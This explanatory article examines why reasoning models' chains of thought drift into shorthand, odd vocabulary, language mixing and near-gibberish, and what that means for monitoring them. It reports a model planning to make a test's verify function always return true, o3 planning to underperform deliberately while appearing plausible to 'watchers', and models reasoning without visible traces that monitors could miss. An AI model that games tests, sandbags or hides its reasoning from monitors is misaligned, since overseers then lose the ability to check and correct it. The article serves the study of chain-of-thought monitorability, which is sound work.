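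It explains less about why newer models use non-English words when their questions and reasoning are mostly in English. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, reports measurements by Apollo Research in which text in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. The coherent substitutions resemble human switching, but some of the mixing may be a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong. The card does not give a cause for the increase.

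### Why a switch is weak evidence of a new concept

A model learns both English words and their Chinese equivalents during pretraining, so it can swap one for the other without learning a new concept. The Qwen base model in Li and colleagues' tests already switched between the two languages on about one in seven Chinese problems. If reinforcement learning sharpens behaviours the model already has, the rate should be higher after training.

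Research on models' internal activations also suggests that a model can represent the same concept across languages. Templeton and colleagues found that many features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same thing in several languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is active for text about the bridge in both English and Japanese. A model with such features can keep a concept active while it changes the language of its output.

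Wang and colleagues studied the distilled 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When the model worked on Hindi puzzles, the most probable token at most layers was in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common in both the intermediate layers and the written reasoning. The results from the intermediate layers agree with Wendler and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama models rely on English representations internally even when they work in other languages.

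Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. But the logit lens can show only words in the model's vocabulary, so an intermediate layer may look English because an English word is the closest match to a representation that several languages share. The correlation with the written reasoning is also based on only seven difficulty levels, and the researchers did not test whether altering the activations changed the output language. Still, under both interpretations, the model could determine much of a word's meaning before determining its language. A language switch could then come from a change in the last few layers that leaves the underlying concept unchanged.

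Language mixing could still accompany a new concept. Stronger evidence of a new concept would be a Chinese word that a model consistently used in a sense unknown to Chinese readers, similar to the odd English vocabulary in some reasoning traces.

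## What does drifted reasoning look like, and how common is it?

Language drift takes several forms. Some traces only leave out small words, as people do in hurried notes. Others use familiar words in unfamiliar senses, repeat a few words for lines at a time, or stop resembling any human language. One trace may contain all of these forms, but some make it much harder to read than others, so estimates of how common drift is depend on which forms one counts.

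### Clipped shorthand

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) gives an example from a reasoning model in the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The model had to repair a small code repository, and wrote: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." It then considered making a function called "verify" always return true, so that the tests would pass without a real solution. A "to" is missing and the last two sentences have no verb, but the meaning of the quoted text is clear.

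DeepSeek-V3.2 does something similar on puzzles about the order of events. It begins its traces in nearly complete sentences. Later it drops verbs, especially forms of "to be", leaves out the spaces after commas and shortens names, such as "Dog" to "Dg".

Results from Baker and colleagues also indicate how readable such text is. During a training run, they used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor for cheating. It caught 95% of cases involving two widespread ways of skipping the tests when it could read the reasoning traces, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs of the model being trained. GPT-4o could therefore still get a good deal of information from the shorthand. However, noticing a plan to "fudge" a test takes less understanding than following a whole argument, so a high detection rate doesn't mean that every step was clear.

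### Ordinary words in odd uses

The best-known strange vocabulary comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which o3 plans to do badly on purpose but still "to appear plausible to watchers". Here "watchers" means people who might check its work, which a reader can guess from the context.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) lists "scoreboard" and "aggregator" as other words that o3 used for whatever might be scoring or overseeing it. Their meanings shifted during training. The researchers found these uses only through extensive manual review, since a sentence about a scoreboard doesn't look unusual to a reader.

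Some of o3's other usages are odd in grammar as well as meaning. In excerpts from before its safety training, the model refers to itself as "Myself" instead of "I", and writes that overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation", which makes sense if one skips "vantage of".

The meaning of a name can also drift. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as the safety group Redwood Research. According to OpenAI, the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A reader who saw only one such trace would probably take the name for a factual mistake.

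### Repeated words and dots

In another o3 trace that 1a3orn quotes, the model starts a sentence about whether anyone will run further tests and continues "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". It then repeats "overshadow", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. The words are all English but form no evident sentence. The model can recover from such a passage. After a similar loop of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", it writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the question of what to answer.

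GPT-5's traces in METR's evaluation contained long runs of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay counted exactly 16 dots in nearly every block. If the model had been using the dots to keep a tally, the blocks would presumably have varied in length. But METR had cut some dots and spaces for brevity, so the published excerpts can't rule out a tally.

### Near-gibberish

The most extreme examples come from DeepSeek-R1. One chemistry question asks how many products can form when bromobenzene with one deuterium (heavy hydrogen) atom reacts with sodium amide. The model first restates the question in ordinary English. Later it writes "benz Sibelius" where "benzyne", a short-lived molecule formed partway through the reaction, would make sense. Near the end it writes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and shortly afterwards it gives an answer.

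Even the worst passages contain some intelligible chemistry. At one point the model correctly writes, amid unrelated words, that removing HBr forms a benzyne with its extra bond between carbons 1 and 6. It also writes that no deuterium remains in the ring, which is wrong because removing HBr takes away an ordinary hydrogen atom and leaves the deuterium in place. A chemist could correct this error, but would first have to pick it out from the surrounding nonsense.

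### A survey of 14 models

The chemistry trace comes from the broadest survey of legibility so far, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose gave 14 models the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

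Each trace received a score, with higher numbers for less legible text. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a passage with a score of 1 reads like somebody thinking aloud, and a 3 includes some condensed text. Readers start to have real difficulty above 5. At 7 or 8, relevant words are mixed with unrelated ones.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 4.59, DeepSeek-R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the two distilled models averaged about 3.3. These averages don't show how often a model writes gibberish. A model could average 4.3 because all its traces are mildly awkward to read and score close to 4, or because half are perfectly clear and score 1 while the other half are nearly unreadable and score 7.6.

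If individual scores typically vary by about two points, chance could also easily produce small gaps between models, such as the 0.29-point gap between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. The survey therefore gives only weak evidence that DeepSeek's efforts to make DeepSeek-R1 more readable improved its legibility on these questions.

Differences within a trace are more informative. Jose divided traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and graded each one. The opening was usually very legible, but later chunks fell short of that much more often. Harder questions also led to less legible reasoning, even after adjusting for trace length. Yet the models always returned to legible text for the final answer, even after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so it is unlikely that they had simply lost the ability to stay coherent over a long text.

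An earlier abstract of the paper reported that larger models reasoned less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way. But in a later account, Jose found that illegibility was mostly unrelated to model size.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced illegible text, and Jose takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility in DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All three models come from the same base model. But DeepSeek further trained DeepSeek-V3 on example answers and human preferences, both of which favour tidy prose, so this compares two kinds of post-training rather than a model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 probably also writes shorter answers, which would leave less room for the deterioration that appears late in long traces.

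All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegibly, but those four models come from only two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the pattern may not be general. Qwen3-235B's result is also harder to interpret because Alibaba fine-tuned the model twice on clean reasoning traces, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

Claude is also an imperfect comparison, because Anthropic has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the reasoning text of models before Claude 4.5. Claude's legible reasoning shows that a capable reasoning model can write clearly, but not that Claude would have done so if Anthropic had rewarded only its answers.

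### Could faulty hosting explain the gibberish?

People who had used DeepSeek-R1 extensively were surprised by Jose's results, because they usually found its traces quite readable. Some suspected that the companies hosting the model were causing the problem. DeepSeek publishes the model's parameters, so many companies run their own copies. A company that compresses the parameters too much or sets the sampling temperature too high could get nonsense from a model that works properly elsewhere.

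Jose replied that hosting faults weren't enough to explain the results. The critics seem to have accepted this, though some still doubt that the scores represent DeepSeek-R1's normal behaviour. One of them read hundreds of traces from DeepSeek's models and other open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and found plenty of shorthand but no gibberish that seemed to arise naturally.

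The legible final answers are some evidence for Jose's view. A fault that became worse as the text grew longer should have damaged the final answer most, since it comes last. But a fault in sampling could spare the answer. When a model is exploring a problem, dozens of next words may be plausible, so a high temperature can easily make it choose a bad one. When it is summing up a conclusion it has already reached, few words fit, so the same temperature does less harm.

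There is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 can produce near-gibberish, but it is still uncertain how often it does so under normal conditions. Repeating the survey on the original parameters, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and a record of every trace, would give a better estimate.

### How often o3 used its odd words

Striking excerpts may also be cherry-picked. If researchers read a thousand traces and print only the strangest one, readers will get a false idea of the other 999. Counting words across whole sets of traces avoids this problem because nobody chooses which passages to include.

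Schoen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning traces and in web text from around 2017. They were studying whether training could stop o3 from scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The technology news site The Decoder reports that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in the traces, with "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as frequent.

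A ratio this large is possible only because the word is rare to begin with. Suppose a word makes up one in ten million words on the web. At 60,000 times that rate, it would appear about 60 times in a trace of 10,000 words. That is very frequent for such a rare word, but it is still only 0.6% of the text.

The odd words were more frequent on GPQA's science questions than in the tests for scheming. A test for scheming gives a model reasons to write about observers, appearances and concealment, so a word like "illusions" might fit naturally there, but a chemistry question gives it no such reason. The vocabulary therefore can't be just a product of the unusual situations in which safety researchers test models. Its greater frequency on ordinary problems also makes it less likely that o3 adopted it mainly to hide a scheme.

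The counts largely refute the claim that the published examples were cherry-picked. Schoen and colleagues also printed randomly selected traces next to most of the ones they had chosen. One sceptic had guessed that about one trace in a thousand was like the published examples, but withdrew the guess after seeing the counts and accepted that the odd words were very common.

Selection still biases the counts somewhat, because researchers counted words they had already noticed. Web text is also a loose standard of comparison, because any specialised writing uses some words thousands of times more often, as a geometry textbook does with "hypotenuse". Counts from other models' traces on the same science questions would show more clearly what is peculiar to o3. Word counts also don't separate a stray "vantage" in a clear sentence from a line that only repeats "vantage".

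OpenAI's figures for "Redwood" are easier to interpret because they are plain rates. In its tests for scheming, the name appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens, or at most three to four times in a 10,000-token trace. Across five of those tests, it appeared more often than "OpenAI".

People disagree about how far this vocabulary extends beyond OpenAI. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, Jose named Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as other models with strange traces, and QwQ as a milder case. Others who have read traces from many developers consider o3 an outlier. They find the traces of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3. The disagreement is mostly about odd vocabulary and gibberish, while clipped shorthand appears in most open-weight reasoning models.

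### What outsiders can read in late 2026

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can run them and read their full traces. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google, which once displayed Gemini's reasoning, now does the same. For these companies' models, outsiders depend on excerpts and statistics that the developers, or evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, choose to publish.

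A handful of traces and one statistic on non-Latin text are too little to show whether OpenAI's later models write more normally than o3. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble o3's and include some of the same words, such as "marinade" and "illusions". Two published traces from GPT-5.2 contain none of these words but are otherwise similar in style. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex used far more non-Latin text than its predecessors.

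The more pressing concern by the end of 2026 was reasoning that models don't write down at all. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make traces less useful for monitoring, which are solving problems without a trace and controlling what a trace contains. The study found that base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a trace, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

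The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the newer models could increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. The magazine also reports that in some tests, the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor.

If perplexity has this effect, traces could become less informative even if reinforcement learning stayed the same, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. draganover (2026) makes this argument in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the informativeness of traces in their own models.

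Unwritten reasoning is a different problem from drifted language, and measures of drift can miss it. An empty trace contains no odd words, and a short, tidy one would probably score very well on Jose's scale. A developer could therefore report that its traces had become more legible even though they showed less of how the model reached its answers.

### Astra's missing steps

This became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The technology news site The Stack quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that Astra often writes shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and that it more often leaves the trace empty or nearly empty. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

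Press reports offered the model's design as an explanation. An ordinary language model runs the computation for each token through its layers once, and extends its reasoning by writing more tokens. A model with "recurrent depth" runs the computation through some of its layers repeatedly before writing anything, so it can do more work per token without leaving a record of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that Astra uses the technique to a limited extent. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, and was more worried that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence later. Greenblatt feared that a future model might do all or almost all of its reasoning this way.

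OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline in what Astra's traces reveal. The Stack reports that the decline accompanied an improvement in the model's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. But OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. OpenAI's claim and the study's finding can both be true if Astra's changes were not among those, or if their effect was small, but the public evidence doesn't show which. According to TNW, OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited the visible reasoning to make the model more capable, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "confused reporting" could set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

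### Dense wording in ordinary replies

Unusual wording also appears in the text that models write for users. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They measured features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. These included nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and things described as doing what normally only living creatures do (a conversation "is eating its own tail"). They also counted stacks of three or more nouns, rare word pairs, long distances between grammatically related words, and clauses that omit an optional "that".

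All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences and more of these lifelike verbs than human writers did. In conversation, most also used longer grammatical dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that". However, the human texts were only roughly equivalent. The human baseline for chat was film and television subtitles, in which people talk in shorter, simpler exchanges than somebody asking an AI system for advice.

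To compare texts with the same meaning, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. The models' original sentences usually had more of the difficult features than the back-translated versions, so a plainer wording had often been available. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, though, and would probably simplify a good human writer's prose too. The smaller Llama models' sentences changed least, which suggests that translation doesn't produce the whole difference.

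The Olmo models provide the closest comparison, since they include a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a reasoning version. The gap between original and translated text was larger in each model than in the one before, and in the reasoning version it was as large as in the frontier models. But newer models are not always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap.

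## Why does the language of reasoning drift?

Reinforcement learning had changed the language of neural networks before anyone used it to train reasoning models. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) gave small networks goals and some meaningless symbols, and the networks developed codes that combined the symbols into longer messages. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) started with networks that already wrote human language and trained them on games in which one player must tell another which item is the target. During training, the language drifted and some words changed meaning.

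In those games, a message had to make sense to a second network, but a reasoning model can earn its reward even if nobody else understands its trace. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) investigated whether this freedom is enough to let the language of a trace drift, using three theorems and an experiment on small models.

### Drift as a distance from human writing

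For a question x, let P be the probability of each combination of trace and answer in human writing, and π its probability under the model. Sullivan and Koller define the model's language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[ D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in GRPO's KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each text and averages it over human writing. The 𝔼 then averages the result over questions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Nobody can calculate P in full, but the theorems require only that it exists.

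Suppose people answer a question with trace A in 90% of cases and trace B in 10%, and both traces lead to the correct answer. A model that uses A only 1% of the time has a drift of

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}$$

If the model's use of A falls to 0.01%, the drift rises to about 8.0 nats. Each further hundredfold fall adds about 4.1 nats, so the drift has no upper limit. The reward stays the same throughout because the model always answers correctly.

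Sullivan and Koller prove that drift can grow like this from any starting model. They represent a training run as a series of versions of the model, π₀ to πₙ, in which the average reward never falls. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\sup_{\pi_0, \dots, \pi_n} \text{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty$$

where sup is the upper limit over all such runs. For each question, the proof picks the trace that people are least likely to write, attaches the correct answer, and gives this response a growing share of the model's output. The reward doesn't fall as the share grows, while the drift increases without limit.

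Supervised fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because its loss depends on the wording of the trace as well as on the answer. For runs in which the loss on the example texts never rises, Theorem 2 gives a finite limit γ:

$$\sup_{\pi_0, \dots, \pi_n} \text{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma < \infty$$

Suppose the examples use traces A and B in the human proportions, and the model starts by using each half the time, which is a drift of 0.37 nats. The loss then equals the drift plus a constant, so if the loss never rises during training, the drift can't exceed 0.37 nats. If the examples differ from human writing, there is still a limit, but it may be very large. For instance, if one text is a million times as common in human writing as in the examples, the formula for γ gives a limit of about a million nats or more.

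Theorem 3 concerns a developer who tries to cap drift. If R is the average reward, then for every cap ε there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi) > \max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} R(\pi)$$

The best possible model never gives a wrong answer, but human writing contains some wrong answers. Reducing the chance of a wrong answer to zero makes the drift infinite, so any finite cap on drift reduces the reward somewhat. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers working on the hardest tasks can't make traces easier to monitor without losing performance.

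### Readable text can have a high drift score

This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because drift as the paper defines it is not the same as illegibility. Traces A and B could both be clear English, and the model that switched from one to the other would still have a drift of 3.8 nats. A model that imitates human writing perfectly half the time and produces gibberish the other half would have a drift of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because every human text is half as probable under this model as in human writing. The measure averages over what people write, so it detects human phrases the model has dropped but largely misses strange ones it has added.

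A model can also gain the extra reward in Theorem 3 without changing its traces, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that writes the same traces but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 0.60. In this example, capping drift at 0.6 nats would lead to about one more wrong answer in ten thousand.

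They reply that on a problem most people fail, human traces usually lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept those traces but gave correct answers would be using the same words to mean something else. But a model could also improve by writing the successful human traces more often. Suppose people solve a problem 10% of the time, and the model solves it 99% of the time with the same successful traces, every line of which a person could have written. Its drift is again 3.8 nats, because the definition counts making fewer human mistakes as drift.

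Theorem 1 shows only that drift is possible. Its proof uses only the starting model and the drifted one, and doesn't describe how GRPO would get from one to the other. In the example with traces A and B, every answer is correct, so every advantage is zero and GRPO favours neither trace. If some answers were wrong, the simplified model that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed would predict that A gains faster than B, because A is more common. Reward would then reinforce the usual human wording, so drift would require something else to make the unusual wording more successful or more frequent.

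### Testing the link with new tasks

Sullivan and Koller agree that permitting drift is different from causing it. They propose that drift is a side effect of learning something new. According to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model. If the base model can already do a task sometimes, sharpening is the closest solution, and the wording can stay much the same. If it can't, training has to find new behaviour, and new wording may come with it because the reward doesn't preserve the old wording.

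To test this, they trained three base models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In separate runs, each model learned either from worked solutions, by supervised fine-tuning, or from rewards for correct answers, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

They measured legibility by how early a reader could predict the model's answer. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each partial trace to three small assistant models without the question. The readers had to predict the original model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The legibility figures below compare the areas under the resulting curves. A negative figure means that the traces from RLVR were less legible than those from fine-tuning. For mutual legibility, the readers were the other four models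 of the same type and training method.

| Model | Base model, first answer | Base model, last answer | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | Mutual legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

After answering, the base models went on to invent and answer more questions until they reached the length limit, and only the last answer counted towards the reward. Learning to stop therefore accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen's gain. The other two models had few correct first answers, so they had less to gain from stopping. Sullivan and Koller take the improvement in these two models as a sign of new behaviour, and these were also the two whose traces were less legible after RLVR.

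The difference in legibility doesn't seem to come from a difference in accuracy. When Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, the figures were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen. To check that the models used their traces, they also replaced each trace with one of similar length from another problem. This lowered the probability of the original answer in every group of models, although by only 0.05 in one of the fine-tuned Gemma runs.

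The printed examples are clumsy but mostly easy to understand. In one problem, a man takes a newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with RLVR calls $100 "the total cost of the dog" before correctly concluding that the grooming costs $70. In another, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer, and the model writes "2 - 25 = 23". The reward doesn't penalise the reversed subtraction because the answer is right. One of the fine-tuned Gemma models writes "15 - 15 = 5". Sullivan and Koller interpret the confusion between the dog and its grooming as a change in what the words refer to, but the Llama model is so small that it could also simply have made a mistake.

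A more serious gap is that the experiment compares RLVR with fine-tuning but doesn't measure the legibility of the base models' own traces. Fine-tuning on tidy worked solutions could have made Llama's and Gemma's traces clearer while RLVR left them about as clear as before. The assistant models that served as readers had probably also been trained on many solutions in GSM8K's style, which would make text that resembles the fine-tuning data easier for them to predict. Because the score depends on when the answer becomes predictable, a trace that repeats known facts before it starts calculating may score badly even if every sentence is clear.

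The evidence that the tasks were new to Llama and Gemma is also weak. Llama's increase from about 8% to 23% could be sharpening, and Sullivan and Koller didn't sample the base models often enough to rule this out. Qwen, the only model they classed as sharpening, also differs from the others in its pretraining data. With only three small models and one set of problems, the link between new tasks and drift remains a hypothesis. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they haven't tested Theorem 3 experimentally.

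Sullivan and Koller think the mutual legibility results suggest that each run drifts in its own direction. If so, even a model with the same training might be unable to monitor another. But the fine-tuned models would be expected to read one another well because they all learned from the same worked solutions, whereas the models trained with RLVR had no common text to imitate. Differences in mathematical skill may also have affected how well the models could continue one another's calculations. A better test would compare how well a model follows its own traces with how well models from other seeds follow them.

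### Do length penalties create a private shorthand?

Developers often reduce the reward for long answers, because every token costs money to generate. DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that drops verbs and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" on ordering puzzles. The penalty is one possible explanation for the model's compact language.

The token counts don't fit this explanation very well. The essayist 1a3orn found that "Dog" takes one token but "Dg" takes two. One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. 1a3orn thinks the model is imitating people's hurried notes from its pretraining data. Another trace contained a Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with its last character replaced by one that sounds the same. People often make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which the model doesn't do.

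A length penalty could still favour note-taking, since leaving out whole words saves tokens even if some abbreviations don't. In that case, the model would have learned the style in pretraining, and the penalty would make it use the style more often.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the research mentoring programme SPAR, tried to produce compressed reasoning by training a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to solve mathematics problems within a set number of tokens. After 8,000 examples with targets of either 10 or 500 tokens, the model had learned to write shorter reasoning that was still legible. When the target was 10 tokens, it used about 270 and was 86.5% accurate, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500.

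Stricter training made the model stop reasoning before it developed a code. After about 30,000 examples with a target of 50 tokens, it mostly filled the space with empty statements. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the task is to find the distance between them when A finishes. The model wrote that the runners' speeds were known and twice gave the result as 14 metres. The correct distance is 56 metres, because B takes 25 seconds to run the 200 metres. In another run, the researchers gradually lowered the target until answers averaged about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the reasoning was still generally legible.

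These models were small, and the reward penalised them for missing the target in either direction, so a larger model under a more forgiving penalty might behave differently. Sullivan and Koller cite *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), in which researchers prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read but models can still use. Models may therefore have this ability without being trained under a length penalty. But the SPAR experiments suggest that pressure for shorter answers isn't enough to make models use it.

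### Noise and unstable training

The SPAR researchers found it easier to produce strange text by adding randomness. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a sampling temperature of 1.5, with an extra reward for less predictable output. The model gradually filled its traces with stray tokens while its accuracy on GSM8K rose or stayed stable. In one trace about saving for a phone, fragments of code and characters from several scripts appear between clear steps, but the model still subtracts $240 from $800 and divides the remaining $560 by $80 to get seven weeks.

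A high temperature puts random tokens into all kinds of answers, including correct ones, and GRPO gives those tokens the same credit as the useful steps. The model also gets practice in reaching an answer despite the interruptions. On GSM8K, little or no strange text appeared at a temperature of 1.3 or without the extra reward. But a model trained at 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from a larger collection learned to write some nonsense even without the extra reward, and it continued to do so when sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1.

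Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the direction of drift is at least partly predictable. The base model may already be more likely to produce certain tokens when its output becomes erratic, though the researchers hadn't tested this.

They also reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from its reference model. Even with this direct reward, the model often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of repeated characters, since that was an easy way to collect the reward without changing the solution.

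Few developers would train at such high temperatures or reward a model for diverging, but there is some evidence from more realistic training. Researchers at Meta reported that gibberish usually receives less reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later if some successful answers contain it, especially on long software tasks.

### Wording inherited from earlier models

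A model can pick up odd wording from fine-tuning on an earlier model's text, rather than from its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI found a clear case in ChatGPT's ordinary replies, where references to goblins and other creatures became unusually common. *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit mainly to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded a playful style. Some of the rewarded replies mentioned the creatures, so the model began to mention them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's own text in supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit and spread it beyond that personality.

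The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward in this case depended on style, unlike in outcome-based training. But reusing a model's text can pass on a verbal habit whatever its cause, and this could also happen with reasoning traces.

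1a3orn suspects that GPT-5's traces share some of o3's odd words because OpenAI, to save time, trained its newer models partly on o3's traces. This is a guess, and a shared base model could also explain the resemblance. Under either explanation, o3 and GPT-5 shouldn't count as two independent cases of the same drift.

### What safety training did to o3

OpenAI researchers examined versions of o3 saved while it was learning to perform tasks, before its safety training, and looked at how it used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the situation described in the prompt, such as a hidden grader. In one test that involved falsifying records, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight while its traces stayed about the same length, so longer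 traces can't explain that increase.

This is the best public evidence that training a leading model for capability can change how it uses words. But some of the change may have come from what the model was reasoning about. A model that reasons about graders more often will call them "watchers" more often, even if the word still means people who watch. "Scoreboard" is a clearer case of a changed meaning if the model uses it for an unseen grading system that has no scoreboard.

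The repeated filler seems to have a different origin. Bronson Schoen, who led the study, has compared transcripts from the released version of o3 with transcripts from before its safety training. Strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much less common in the earlier transcripts, which Schoen likens to hurried phone notes that only their writer can read. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and Schoen concludes, with some surprise, that the safety training was largely responsible for the repetition.

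OpenAI has released only a few complete transcripts from this earlier stage, so outsiders can't measure how large the change was. But if Schoen is right, the worst of o3's language came from a method for which Sullivan and Koller prove a limit on drift. That would be consistent with their theorem, because the limit can be very high, and they note that a particular fine-tuning run may drift more than a particular run of reinforcement learning. But it would also show that the theorem is little help in predicting which of two real models will be easier to read.

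### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that word meanings will shift under outcome-based reinforcement learning unless developers take steps to prevent it. The main evidence is o3's changing vocabulary and the poor readability of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Schoen adds that human languages also drift apart when their speakers are isolated. Schoen worries that a monitor may miss a model's intentions if familiar words have acquired new meanings. Schoen doesn't claim that models will invent an entirely new language or fall into endless repetition, and thinks developers could probably prevent much of the drift without sacrificing much.

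1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer who has studied many models' traces, consider o3 an outlier and think that solving hard problems doesn't require its style. nostalgebraist thinks that the wording depends on details of the training setup, especially the traces a model starts from, and that a good starting point can keep traces readable. 1a3orn accepts that models may develop some jargon but thinks that calling graders "watchers" is far from inventing a new language.

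One piece of evidence for widespread drift has weakened since the dispute began. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 using the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. The model also answered more questions correctly with the new host, although both hosts appeared to compress its parameters to the same degree.

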